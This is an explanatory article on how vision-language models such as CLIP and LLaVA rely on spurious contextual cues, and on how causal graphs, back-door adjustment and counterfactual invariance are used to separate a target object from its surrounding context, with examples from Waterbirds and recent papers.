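# Causal graphs and spurious contextual cues in vision-language models

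## What is a spurious contextual cue, and what is a causal graph?

A vision-language model is a computer model that relates images to text, for example by picking the caption that best fits a photograph or by answering a question about one. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures with accompanying text, in which certain things often appear together, such as gulls with water, cows with grass, and frisbees with parks. A trained model can use an object's surroundings to recognise the object. It can also name an object that isn't there, because that object usually appears in those surroundings.

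The *target concept* is the object or attribute that a user asks the model to recognise or describe. A *context variable* is anything else in the scene, such as the background or a second object, that tends to occur with the target concept. A *spurious contextual cue* is a context variable that raises the model's score for a target concept because the two co-occurred in training, and that misleads the model when one appears without the other. Newer models still have this problem. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding such associations without a labelled task, describes vision-language models as prone to them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the models' hallucinations, in which a model mentions objects that are not in the image, to objects and backgrounds that co-occur in the training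 data.

Counting how often two things occur together does not show why they do. A park may attract dogs and frisbee players separately, or the dogs may prompt people to bring out frisbees, and the count can be the same in both cases. A causal graph represents each such hypothesis as variables joined by arrows. One can use the arrows to derive which correlations to expect and what would happen if somebody changed the scene.

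### How the models get from an image to an answer

Contrastive vision-language models place images and texts in one vector space and score how well they match. CLIP, the best known, has two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between every image and every text. They then adjusted the networks to raise the similarity of the N genuine pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

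To classify a new photograph, one turns the class names into captions such as "a photo of a dog", embeds them all and picks the caption closest to the image. Engineers call this zero-shot classification, since the model gets no training on the particular list of classes. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write the rule as

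arg maxᵢ φ(x)ᵀψ(yᵢ),

where x is the photograph, yᵢ the caption for class i, φ the image network and ψ the text network. The photograph enters as a single vector φ(x), with dog, lawn and sky all folded into it. Each training caption likewise applied to a whole photograph. Nothing in the procedure forces the word "frisbee" to attach to the plastic disc and leave the grass alone.

Generative vision-language models (papers call them LVLMs or MLLMs) take an image and a prompt and write text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described LLaVA, an early and much-copied design. A CLIP image encoder turns the image into feature vectors Z. A trained matrix W maps these into the space in which the language model represents words, H = W·Z, and the language model receives the resulting "visual tokens" alongside the prompt. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of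 a word) at a time. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a far larger family of models that still has the same three parts: a vision encoder, a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and a language model. In all of these models, context can affect the output in two ways. The image features may already mix the lawn with the frisbee, as in CLIP. Each new token also depends on the text so far, so after "a dog leaps across the park to catch a" the word "frisbee" is probable almost regardless of the pixels.

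### When context helps and when it misleads

How much does co-occurrence in the training data matter? Qu and Xie counted word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and computed for each pair its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

PMI is zero when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they do so more often. Dividing by the words' separate frequencies matters because rare pairs often consist of rare words, and CLIP is worse on rare words anyway. Qu and Xie then had an image generator draw scenes for 200,000 pairs, each made up of an object for CLIP to classify and an accessory. Accuracy correlated strongly with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. Qu and Xie report that the generator drew unlikely pairs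 realistically, so poor image quality does not seem to explain the result. The association also appeared, though more weakly, in edited real photographs. It carried over to LLaVA, which tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often co-occur, whatever the true answer.

*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derives from CLIP's training objective how the model learns to associate objects with backgrounds. The paper splits an image's embedding into parts due to the object, the background, and their combination. The more often an object and a background occur together in the training pairs, the more strongly training increases the similarity between the background part of the image embedding and the text embedding for the object. A picture of the background alone can then score well for an object it does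 not contain.

Using context is no mistake in itself, though, and people do it all the time. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that surroundings help a viewer work out what a partly hidden object might be. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, start from the observation that an object in the air is more likely to be an airplane than a pig. A small grey blur beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, and a model that ignored the keyboard would do worse on most desks. Bomatter and colleagues built a recogniser that makes one prediction from the object alone and another from object and context together, then averages them:

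y = p · y(object) + (1 − p) · y(object and context),

where p is the recogniser's confidence in the prediction from the object alone. If the mug is in plain view, the table under it hardly counts; if the mug is a smudge, the table counts a good deal. A recogniser that always leans on context, they point out, can go wrong when the context is unusual.

A helpful cue therefore becomes misleading when its pairing with the object changes. According to Peng and colleagues, the background's contribution to CLIP's score supports the right answer while object and background go together as they did in training. When the object appears against a background where it was rarely seen in training, the same contribution favours whichever class used to appear there.

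The word "spurious" has more than one meaning in this literature. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or that a third variable drives both correlated variables (Bell and Wang, 2024). Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found very few that use this definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not generalise to new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does social harm.

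A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not another. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The tide does not affect the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense. Yet it will still hold next month, and a model that predicted one from the other might do fairly well. By contrast, a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by pasture and desert calls a cow in the desert a camel. The main concern with contextual cues is failure on new data, and whether a cue will fail depends on where people mean to use the model.

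A formal definition in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, has the same problem. It requires a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label, but in the training set the attribute predicts the label fairly well. The definition therefore only makes sense if "non-predictive" refers to settings where the pairing no longer holds.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The usual test of such a pairing is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assembled for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins, mallards and so on) count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The background is either water, meaning ocean or lake, or land, meaning bamboo or broadleaf forest. Two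 bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. In the training set Sagawa and colleagues put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set they divided each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
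| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

*Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, each of which is a combination of target and context. Average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by the size of each group in the training set. With that weighting, a classifier that recognised backgrounds perfectly and ignored the birds would have an average accuracy of about 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

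Actual classifiers came close to this. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training early, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%.

That classifier learned the 95-to-5 pairing from Waterbirds. CLIP, used zero-shot, is not trained on Waterbirds, so if backgrounds mislead it, it must have learned the association from its web data. Peng and colleagues report a considerable drop from CLIP's best group to its worst across several image encoders. This gap alone does not show that backgrounds mislead CLIP, since one bird type may be harder to recognise than the other. Comparing the same bird type on water and on land is a cleaner test of the background's effect.

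Waterbirds has other weaknesses. Its images are made by cutting and pasting, and Bomatter and colleagues complain that such images generally have unnatural lighting, outlines, sizes and positions. Some of the bird labels were also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes a test on a version with corrected labels. The same paper shows that changing the mix of species within the smaller groups noticeably lowers the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods. A model with good worst-group accuracy may therefore still fail on particular species.

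### Arrows, paths and blocking

For the graphs themselves, consider everyday outdoor scenes and four yes-or-no variables. *Park* records whether the scene is a park, *Dog* and *Frisbee* whether it contains a dog or a frisbee, and *Photo* whether somebody takes a picture of it. Suppose that parks attract dogs and also attract frisbee players, that a dog sometimes prompts people to bring out a frisbee, and that passers-by take pictures of dogs and of frisbees. The causal graph then has five arrows:

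Park → Dog, Park → Frisbee, Dog → Frisbee, Dog → Photo, Frisbee → Photo.

An arrow means that one variable directly causes another. If someone changed the first and kept the rest fixed, the chance of the second would change. The variable at the tail is a *parent* of the variable at the head. A missing arrow also represents an assumption, often a stronger one. For example, the lack of an arrow from Park to Photo means that nobody photographs a park for its own sake. The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, so its full technical name is a directed acyclic graph.

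A *path* between two variables is any route along the edges, with or against the arrows. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the junctions that make up longer paths, and the park scene contains all of them.

Park → Dog → Frisbee is a *chain*. A park makes a dog more likely and a dog makes a frisbee more likely, so Park and Frisbee are correlated along this path. Within the scenes that have a dog, or within those that don't, Dog doesn't vary, so the path creates no correlation. Selecting cases by the value of a variable is called *conditioning* on it, and conditioning on the middle variable of a chain *blocks* the path.

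Dog ← Park → Frisbee is a *fork*. Dogs and frisbees would appear together more often than chance predicts even if neither affected the other, because both are more common in parks. Park is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. Conditioning on Park blocks the path, because among park scenes alone, or street scenes alone, the common cause is constant and cannot produce a correlation.

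Dog → Photo ← Frisbee is a *collider*, which behaves in the opposite way. It creates no correlation between Dog and Frisbee by itself, but conditioning on a collider opens the path. Among photographed scenes, one without a dog is more likely to contain a frisbee, because something other than a dog must have prompted the photo. This complicates work with images, since a collection of photographs contains only scenes that somebody chose to photograph.

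A set of variables blocks a longer path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set. It also blocks the path if the path contains a collider and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. (Downstream of Photo might be whether the picture ended up on the internet.) If the set blocks every path between two variables, the two are independent conditional on the set.

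The arrows give no strengths. A *structural causal model* adds these, with a function for each variable that produces it from its parents and some noise. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning*, write the general form as Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ and Uᵢ for unmeasured factors. For the park scene this gives

Park = f₁(U₁)
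Dog = f₂(Park, U₂)
Frisbee = f₃(Park, Dog, U₃)
Photo = f₄(Dog, Frisbee, U₄).

U₂ covers whatever else decides whether a dog is present, such as its owner's working hours. Sunshine would not belong there if it brought out dogs and frisbees alike, because it would then be another common cause and need a place of its own in the graph. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the probability of a complete scene is a product with one factor per variable:

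P(Park) · P(Dog | Park) · P(Frisbee | Park, Dog) · P(Photo | Dog, Frisbee).

### Seeing a dog and placing a dog

Suppose we know only that a scene contains a dog. A frisbee is then more likely, partly because dogs prompt people to bring out frisbees. But the dog is also evidence that the scene is a park, and parks have frisbees with or without dogs.

Now suppose that an experimenter places a dog in scenes chosen at random, including car parks and building sites. The dog's presence is then no evidence of a park. If frisbees become more common in these scenes, the dog caused the increase, because random placement removes the correlation through Park.

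The *do-operator* expresses this difference. P(Frisbee | Dog = 1) is the probability of a frisbee among scenes that contain a dog, while P(Frisbee | do(Dog = 1)) is its probability when someone puts a dog in the scene. In the structural causal model, do(Dog = 1) replaces the function f₂ with the constant 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrow from Park to Dog. If researchers have recorded which scenes are parks, they can use a formula called back-door adjustment to recover the second probability from observations alone.

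This surgery assumes that intervening on one mechanism does not change the others, which Liu, Wei and colleagues state as a principle. The assumption would fail if, for example, the experimenter's van drew a crowd with its own frisbees. Then f₃ would change along with f₂, and the result would reflect the van's effect as well as the dog's.

Conditioning and intervening are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues describe intervening on the middle variable of a chain or fork to block the path, but conditioning on it is enough. At a collider, the two give different results. Conditioning, by selecting only the scenes that somebody photographed, creates a correlation between dogs and frisbees. Intervening, by ordering somebody to photograph every scene, does not, because whether a scene is photographed then doesn't depend on what is in it.

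Waterbirds includes an intervention of this sort. In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues chose each background based on the type of bird, using the 95-to-5 rule, so a graph of that set has an arrow from bird to background. In the test set, each type of bird has an even chance of a water or land background, so the graph has no such arrow. The low scores in the smaller groups come from classifiers that were trained on images produced under the first graph and tested on images produced under the second.

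Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this notation, separates causal questions into three kinds. An *association* question is about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as how probable a frisbee is given that a scene contains a dog. An *intervention* question is about the result of an action, such as how probable a frisbee would be if somebody put a dog in the scene. A *counterfactual* question is about a particular case that has already happened, such as whether a scene that had a dog and a frisbee would still have had the frisbee without the dog.

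Observations are enough to answer a question about association, but a question about intervention requires either an experiment or a causal graph along with the observations. A counterfactual question generally requires the functions too. To answer one, we work out what the noise terms could have been in the actual scene, set Dog to 0, and run the functions again with the same noise. Peng and colleagues ask a counterfactual question about CLIP when they ask whether its prediction would remain if the object appeared in a different environment. Researchers studying CLIP have an advantage over anyone studying parks, because the function from image to score is a program they can run again. But they lack the second image, which would show the same object in a place where nobody photographed it.

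## How does a causal graph separate a target concept from its context?

A causal graph represents a target concept, such as a frisbee, and its context, such as the lawn under it, as two variables with their own causes, even though the model receives both as one grid of pixels. Researchers can then ask what would happen if someone changed one variable and left the other alone. The answer depends on where the arrows in the graph go, and researchers place them quite differently.

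### A reference graph

Let X record whether a scene contains the target, a frisbee, and let Z record whether it contains the context, grass. The two tend to occur together. A simple explanation is a common source C, for instance the kind of place where people take pictures. Parks have both frisbees and grass, so the graph begins with the fork X ← C → Z. Light from the frisbee and from the grass then reaches the camera and forms the image I, which adds X → I and Z → I. Finally the model computes an answer A from the image, which adds I → A. As a structural causal model:

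C = f₁(U₁)
X = f₂(C, U₂)
Z = f₃(C, U₃)
I = f₄(X, Z, U₄)
A = f₅(I)

U₄ covers the lighting, camera angle and so on. The function f₅ is the trained model with a fixed prompt. If the prompt varies, it needs its own variable, Q, with an arrow Q → A.

*CausalGAN* (2017), a paper on image generators, describes the arrows into the image with the phrase "Labels cause the Image". In Waterbirds, these arrows hold by construction. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) treats each Waterbirds picture as a bird layer, a mask and a background, and swaps the background between land and water without changing the bird's pixels.

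Missing arrows in the graph are also assumptions. Omitting an arrow between X and Z assumes that changing the grass would not change the chance of a frisbee. Suppose half of all scenes are parks and half are streets. Frisbees appear in 20% of park scenes and 2% of street scenes, and grass appears in 90% of park scenes and 10% of street scenes. Then 18.2% of scenes with grass contain a frisbee, compared with 3.8% of scenes without grass. But adding grass to every scene would leave the overall share with a frisbee at 11%.

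This may well be false of real lawns, since people go to them to throw frisbees. In that case the graph needs an arrow Z → X. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) draw nearly the same graph and explicitly state the assumption that object and background are correlated, but intervening on either would not change the distribution of the other. They suggest that such correlations often come from a third variable, such as the environment in which the data were collected.

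The graph also has no arrow from C to I, so the kind of place can affect the pixels only through the frisbee and the context. This is wrong if Z records only grass, because parks also have benches and trees. Z has to cover everything about the place that shows in the picture.

Leaving out direct arrows from C, X and Z to A is easier to defend. The model receives only the image and the prompt, so grass can affect the answer only through the pixels. An exception is when the person writing the prompt has seen the scene and asks, say, what the dog is catching.

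In this graph, the model's learned association between grass and frisbees is inside f₅. Training on images in which C linked X to Z produced a function that scores "frisbee" higher when the picture contains grass. That function stays the same after training, even if the model is applied to scenes in which X and Z no longer go together.

The probabilities show the same separation. If we leave C out and keep only the correlation it produces, the probability of a scene, its image and the answer is

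P(X) · P(Z | X) · P(I | X, Z) · P(A | I).

Makar and colleagues consider changes that replace P(Z | X), the factor that relates context to target, but keep P(X) and the process that forms the image the same. The Waterbirds dataset fits this almost exactly. Waterbirds make up 23% of its training set and 22% of its test set, but the share of them shown on water falls from 95% to 50%.

They also assume that one could recover all the relevant information about the object from the image alone. That assumption excludes cases like the grey blur beside a keyboard, where the context helps because the object's own pixels are not enough to identify it.

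### Four published graphs

Published graphs differ from the reference graph in their variables and arrows as well as their notation. *Who Brings the Frisbee* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies generative models that mention absent objects. In its graph, the context affects both the object concept and the answer. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single variable for co-occurrence bias instead of separate variables for object and context. This variable affects the image and the answer. *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different task, locating the part of an image that a phrase describes. Its hidden variable G affects the image, the phrase and the location. In their work on CLIP, Peng and colleagues draw arrows from the image to the object and the scene.

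| Graph | Arrows | Main difference from the reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2024) | context → object concept; context → answer | Context can affect the answer directly |
| Xu and colleagues | co-occurrence bias → image; co-occurrence bias → answer; image → answer; question → answer | Object and context have no variables of their own |
| Peng and colleagues | image → object; image → scene; object → answer; scene → answer; object and scene → interaction → answer; dashed link between object and scene | The image is a parent of its contents |
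| Huang and colleagues (2021) | G → image; G → query; G → location; image → location; query → location | The query and the image share a cause |

In the 2024 graph, Huang and colleagues draw an arrow from context to object concept. They define the object variable as an ideal semantic representation, such as the concept of a car, and the context as a pattern that can alter how the model understands it. The arrow therefore describes an effect on the model's understanding, not a claim that grass makes frisbees appear. They edit the image or the prompt to change the object concept, so the concept must come after the image in the causal order. Yet in deriving one of their prompting methods, they use an arrow from context to the model's input, as if the context were part of the scene. It is hard to see how one variable can be both part of the scene and a pattern that alters the model's understanding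 of the object.

Co-occurrence bias in Xu and colleagues' graph is a similar case. They define it as a statistical pattern in the training data that also reflects the model's tendency to associate things. The graph has an arrow from the bias to the image because images, "particularly those in the training data", contain such patterns, and an arrow from the bias to the answer because the model uses it as a shortcut. But a new photograph does not get its contents from the training set. It may share a pattern in the world with the training images, and that pattern is C in the reference graph. The model's tendency results from training and belongs in f₅. It is the same for every image that one trained model receives, so it cannot by itself produce a correlation across images.

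In the visual grounding graph, G might be a dominant visual context such as horses on grass. It affects both the image and the query, because people write phrases about horses and grass. The arrow from G to the location reflects patterns in where annotated objects appear. For example, most phrases about sheep refer to something near the centre of the picture, and models trained on them tend to pick the centre. "Location" can mean either the region an annotator marked or the region the model predicts. The direct arrow from G is easier to justify for the prediction than for the annotation, because an annotator can see the sheep and mark it wherever it is.

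It helps to give the right answer and the model's answer separate variables, as *COPO* (2025) does. In that paper's graph, the model's answer should depend on causal factors and not on non-causal ones. This division differs from the one between target and context, because a non-causal factor can be part of the target. In one of the paper's examples, a model mistakes a cat for a dog because of the cat's ears and tail.

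### When the image comes before the object

Peng and colleagues begin with images drawn from a distribution p(i | X, Z), so each image depends on the object category X and the background Z. The arrows in their reference graph therefore run from X and Z to the image, but they reverse these arrows in their graph of the model's inference. There, X and Z affect the answer both directly and through an interaction variable R, which represents their combined effect.

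The two sets of arrows are compatible if X and Z mean different things in each. X and Z are the actual frisbee and grass in the arrows pointing into the image, and features that the model computes from the pixels in the arrows pointing out of it. If both sets described the actual frisbee, they would contradict each other, because a photograph cannot put a frisbee on a lawn. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts the second meaning, which it calls the "recognition/inference view". Its object variable consists of hidden states that represent which objects the model infers are in the image, and the paper notes that this variable does not cause the image.

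With hats for the computed features, the two graphs fit together:

C → (X, Z) → I → (X̂, Ẑ) → A.

The difference between X and X̂ matters for interventions. The intervention do(X = 0) removes the frisbee from the scene and so changes the photograph, whereas do(X̂ = 0) keeps the same photograph and overwrites a feature inside the model. The model's answers may differ between the two, because other features may still carry traces of the frisbee after do(X̂ = 0).

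The correlations also differ. Suppose a tightly cropped picture shows only a pale disc. Learning that grass surrounded the disc makes a frisbee more likely and a dinner plate less likely, so X and Z are still correlated given the image. X̂ and Ẑ are uncorrelated once the image is known, because a deterministic encoder always computes the same values from the same image.

### Whether the label causes the image

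Arrow direction also determines how one can test whether a classifier relies on context. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formalise the idea that changing the context should not change the prediction. Let I(z) be the image that would have resulted if the context had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

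f(I(z)) = f(I(z′))

for all contexts z and z′, except perhaps in cases of probability zero. (Veitch and colleagues define this for any kind of input, and their own examples are texts.)

Ordinary photographs do not allow a direct check of invariance, since each shows its scene in only one context. But invariance has testable statistical consequences, which depend on how the label Y came about. In the *anti-causal* direction, the label causes the input, as when a film critic's rating affects what the review says. In the *causal* direction, the input causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful.

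Label and context can also be associated in ways that do not run through the input. They may have a common cause (confounding), or the dataset may include only cases that meet a condition depending on both (selection). For example, if only excellent horror films get at least 100 reviews but most romantic comedies do, a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews will contain a correlation between genre and rating.

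Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy the following, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given":

1. If the label causes the image, f(I) ⊥ Z | Y.
2. If the image causes the label, and Y and Z may share a hidden common cause but selection plays no part, f(I) ⊥ Z.
3. If the image causes the label, selection may play a part but Y and Z share no hidden common cause, and their association is purely spurious, f(I) ⊥ Z | Y.

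An association is purely spurious if Y ⊥ I | W, Z, where W is the part of the image I that the context Z does not affect. Once we know W and Z, the rest of the image provides no more information about the label Y.

An invariant predictor can depend only on W, so the proof uses the blocking rules to determine when W is independent of Z. In the anti-causal graph, W is connected to Z through Y, and conditioning on Y blocks the path. In the causal graph with a hidden common cause U, the path is W → Y ← U → Z. Y is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on Y. With selection, the path is W → Y → S ← Z, where S records whether a case gets into the dataset. Every case in the dataset has S = 1, which opens the path at S, but conditioning on Y blocks it. Pure spuriousness is needed here because the context could otherwise affect the label through the rest of the image.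 Y would then be a collider between W and the rest of the image, and conditioning on Y would open a new path.

In Waterbirds, the bird type came before the picture, so the anti-causal case applies. In the training set, 85% of the pictures with water and under 2% of those with land show a waterbird. A classifier that always named the bird correctly would therefore answer "waterbird" far more often on water. It would satisfy f(I) ⊥ Z | Y but violate f(I) ⊥ Z, so training a model to satisfy f(I) ⊥ Z would train it to make mistakes.

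Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained text classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. On anti-causal product reviews with an artificial cue, the penalty that matched the graph reduced the share of predictions that flipped when the cue changed to 1.4%. The mismatched penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty badly hurt accuracy. On natural anti-causal reviews, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in the text.

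It is less clear which case applies to ordinary photographs. A label is anti-causal if it records what was in the scene, but is caused by the image if it records what an annotator concluded from the picture. The two labels will nearly always agree when the object is in plain view, but an annotator may have relied partly on the grass to identify a half-hidden one. Veitch and colleagues add that it is not obvious how to extend their approach to tasks such as question answering, which is much of what people use generative models for.

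Invariance is also not always desirable, because an invariant predictor must ignore any part of the image that the context affects, even if that part would help in every context. For example, the ripples around a swimming duck depend on both the duck and the water, but they are quite good evidence of a duck.

Satisfying the right independence condition does not guarantee invariance, either. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) give an example in which a variable equals the context with probability one half and its opposite otherwise. The variable is independent of the context because it is "yes" 50% of the time in both contexts, but changing the context would flip every value. They prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same if the context changed.

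Another of their results poses a problem for image classifiers. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the context does not affect. The context affects the image, which is the classifier's only input, so in these models an invariant classifier must give every image the same answer. The exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a model picked at random would almost never be one. Makar and colleagues assume such an exception, in which the image determines all the relevant object information whatever the background. Researchers don't pick causal models at random, though, and a program that pastes birds onto backgrounds may come close to being an exception. In a real park, where the lawn reflects green light onto the frisbee, a classifier can probably be only approximately invariant.

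### Graphs of causes inside a scene

Some papers use the term "causal graph" for something else. In *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs*, Pratama, Han and Ding (2026) build a graph for one picture and one question about it. For the question "Have these people just married?", the graph contains the people, a wedding dress, a suit and a decorated cake, along with the assumption that such a cake indicates a wedding.

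These arrows represent relevance to an answer. A cake is evidence of a wedding but does not cause one, and if anything the wedding caused the cake. The graph also describes a single scene, so it has no common source C and no probability that cakes and weddings occur together. The cake would be a context variable if the target were a wedding, but here it counts as something the model should use.

Pratama and colleagues used these graphs to make ViLCaR, a benchmark of about 12,500 items drawn mainly from existing visual question sets. They removed questions that a model could answer just by detecting an object, and had a vision-language model draft a graph for each remaining question. They used object detectors and CLIP-based similarity scores to discard parts of the graphs that the picture did not support. They then used a language model that saw only the graph to help prune whatever the answer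 did not need. Fifteen people checked a sample of 30 graphs and disagreed less than 15% of the time on each criterion.

The benchmark scores whether a model identifies the relevant factors (causal attribution), whether its reasoning connects them to the conclusion (causal inference), and whether the answer is right. Pratama and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no examples, with ordinary question-and-answer examples, and with causal graphs in the prompt:

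| Score | No examples | Ordinary examples | With graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Causal inference | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Answer accuracy | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

They conclude that such models lack structural guidance more than the ability to reason. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small gains in one model. The near-constant accuracy does support their narrower claim that a model can answer correctly without identifying the relevant factors. But a low attribution score does not show that the model relied on a spurious contextual cue, because the score depends on how well the model's written reasoning matches the graph. Testing whether the cake affected the answer would require changing the cake and checking whether the answer changes.

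## Which paths count as confounding in a vision-language model?

Whether a path is confounding depends on which cause and outcome we are studying. For example, the route from the grass through the image to the answer "frisbee" is part of a confounding path if we are measuring the effect of the frisbee, but it carries the effect itself if we are measuring the effect of the grass. Papers on vision-language models often call context a confounder without specifying which effect is being measured, and some then adjust for confounding that isn't there.

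### The back-door criterion

Pearl's *back-door criterion* tells us which variables to hold fixed so that the remaining correlation between a cause and an outcome reflects only the effect of one on the other. A set of variables satisfies the criterion if:

1. no variable in the set is a descendant of the cause, meaning that no route along the arrows leads from the cause to that variable; and
2. the set blocks every back-door path, meaning every path from cause to outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause.

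The first condition rules out holding fixed anything the cause has influenced, because doing so could hide part of the effect or open a new path at a collider. The second deals with correlations that would exist even if the cause had no effect.

In the reference graph, two paths connect the frisbee X to the answer A:

X → I → A
X ← C → Z → I → A.

The first path is the effect. The second is a back-door path, because parks have more frisbees and more grass, and grass changes the image. We can block it by holding fixed either the kind of place C or the context Z. Holding the image I fixed would also block it, but I is a descendant of X. Once every pixel is fixed, the frisbee can't change the answer, so we would lose the effect along with the confounding.

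Suppose a model ignores frisbees and gives "frisbee" a score of 0.6 whenever the picture shows grass and 0.1 otherwise. In the earlier example of parks and streets, about 83% of scenes with a frisbee have grass, compared with 46% of scenes without one. The average score is therefore 0.51 with a frisbee and 0.33 without, although the frisbee has no effect on the score. If we compare only scenes with grass, or only scenes without it, the difference disappears.

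To measure the effect of the grass, we should hold the frisbee fixed, because the back-door path Z ← C → X → I → A runs through it. The grass has an effect of 0.5 in this example, so a model's reliance on a spurious contextual cue is itself a causal effect of context on the answer. Confounding arises when someone tries to measure that effect, or the frisbee's, from photographs in which grass and frisbees tend to appear together.

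The word "confounder" often has a looser meaning. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) uses it for non-causal features that are statistically related to the label, such as the blue sea behind a turtle. In the reference graph, the common cause is the kind of place, and the background is only a variable on the path. Holding the background fixed blocks that path unless our record of the background is incomplete. If we record the grass but not the benches, a path through the benches stays open. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) doubt that anyone can account for all such factors in natural images.

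### Prompts, hidden states and other routes

Other variables add paths between the frisbee and the answer. H stands for the network's hidden states, and S for whether a picture gets into the collection.

| Path | What it contributes to the measured effect of the frisbee |
|---|---|
| X ← C → Z → I → A | Confounding |
| X ← C → Z → Q → A | Confounding, if the context influences the prompt |
| X → Q → A | Part of the effect, passing through whoever writes the prompt |
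| X → I → H → A | Part of the effect, passing through the network |
| X → S ← Z → I → A | Selection bias, if the collection depends on both frisbee and grass |

If there is an arrow between target and context, its direction affects how we should treat the context. If lawns attract frisbee players (Z → X), grass is a confounder in the strict sense, and holding it fixed is still right. But a duck makes ripples, so the path X → Z → I → A is part of the duck's effect. Holding the ripples fixed would leave only the effect of the duck's own pixels, which may be what a researcher wants to know but is not the total effect of putting a duck on the pond.

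In some published graphs, the direct arrow from context to answer must represent a route through the pixels or the prompt. Giving the model the same prompt with every picture blocks the route through the prompt. Xu and colleagues instead choose questions to suit each picture, asking about absent objects that often appear with an object in the original. They then ask the same question about the original and edited pictures, which holds Q fixed within each pair.

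A language habit, such as the tendency to complete "catch a" with "frisbee", is a property of the trained function f₅ and has no node of its own. The words the model has already written, however, vary from picture to picture. They are mediators, because the image affects them and they affect the next word. But if we want to measure the effect of those words on the next one, the image is a common cause of both, so we would hold the image and prompt fixed and give the model different opening words.

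Hidden states are mediators too. The effect of an internal frisbee feature X̂ on the answer A has a back-door path, X̂ ← I → Ẑ → A, where the image I is the common cause and Ẑ is the grass feature. Researchers have the full image, but holding it fixed also fixes X̂, so they have to overwrite the feature to vary it.

### Selection

Selection can link a target and a context that have no common cause. Suppose frisbees appear in 10% of pictures and grass in 50%, independently. A curator assembling image-caption pairs prefers typical leisure scenes, so she keeps 90% of the pictures with both and 30% of the rest. In her collection, 75% of the frisbee pictures show grass, but only 50% of the pictures without frisbees do.

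The path is X → S ← Z, with a collider at S. It begins with an arrow out of X, so it isn't a back-door path, and the second condition of the criterion doesn't cover it. The first condition rules out holding S fixed, because S is a descendant of X, but anyone who uses the collection already holds S fixed.

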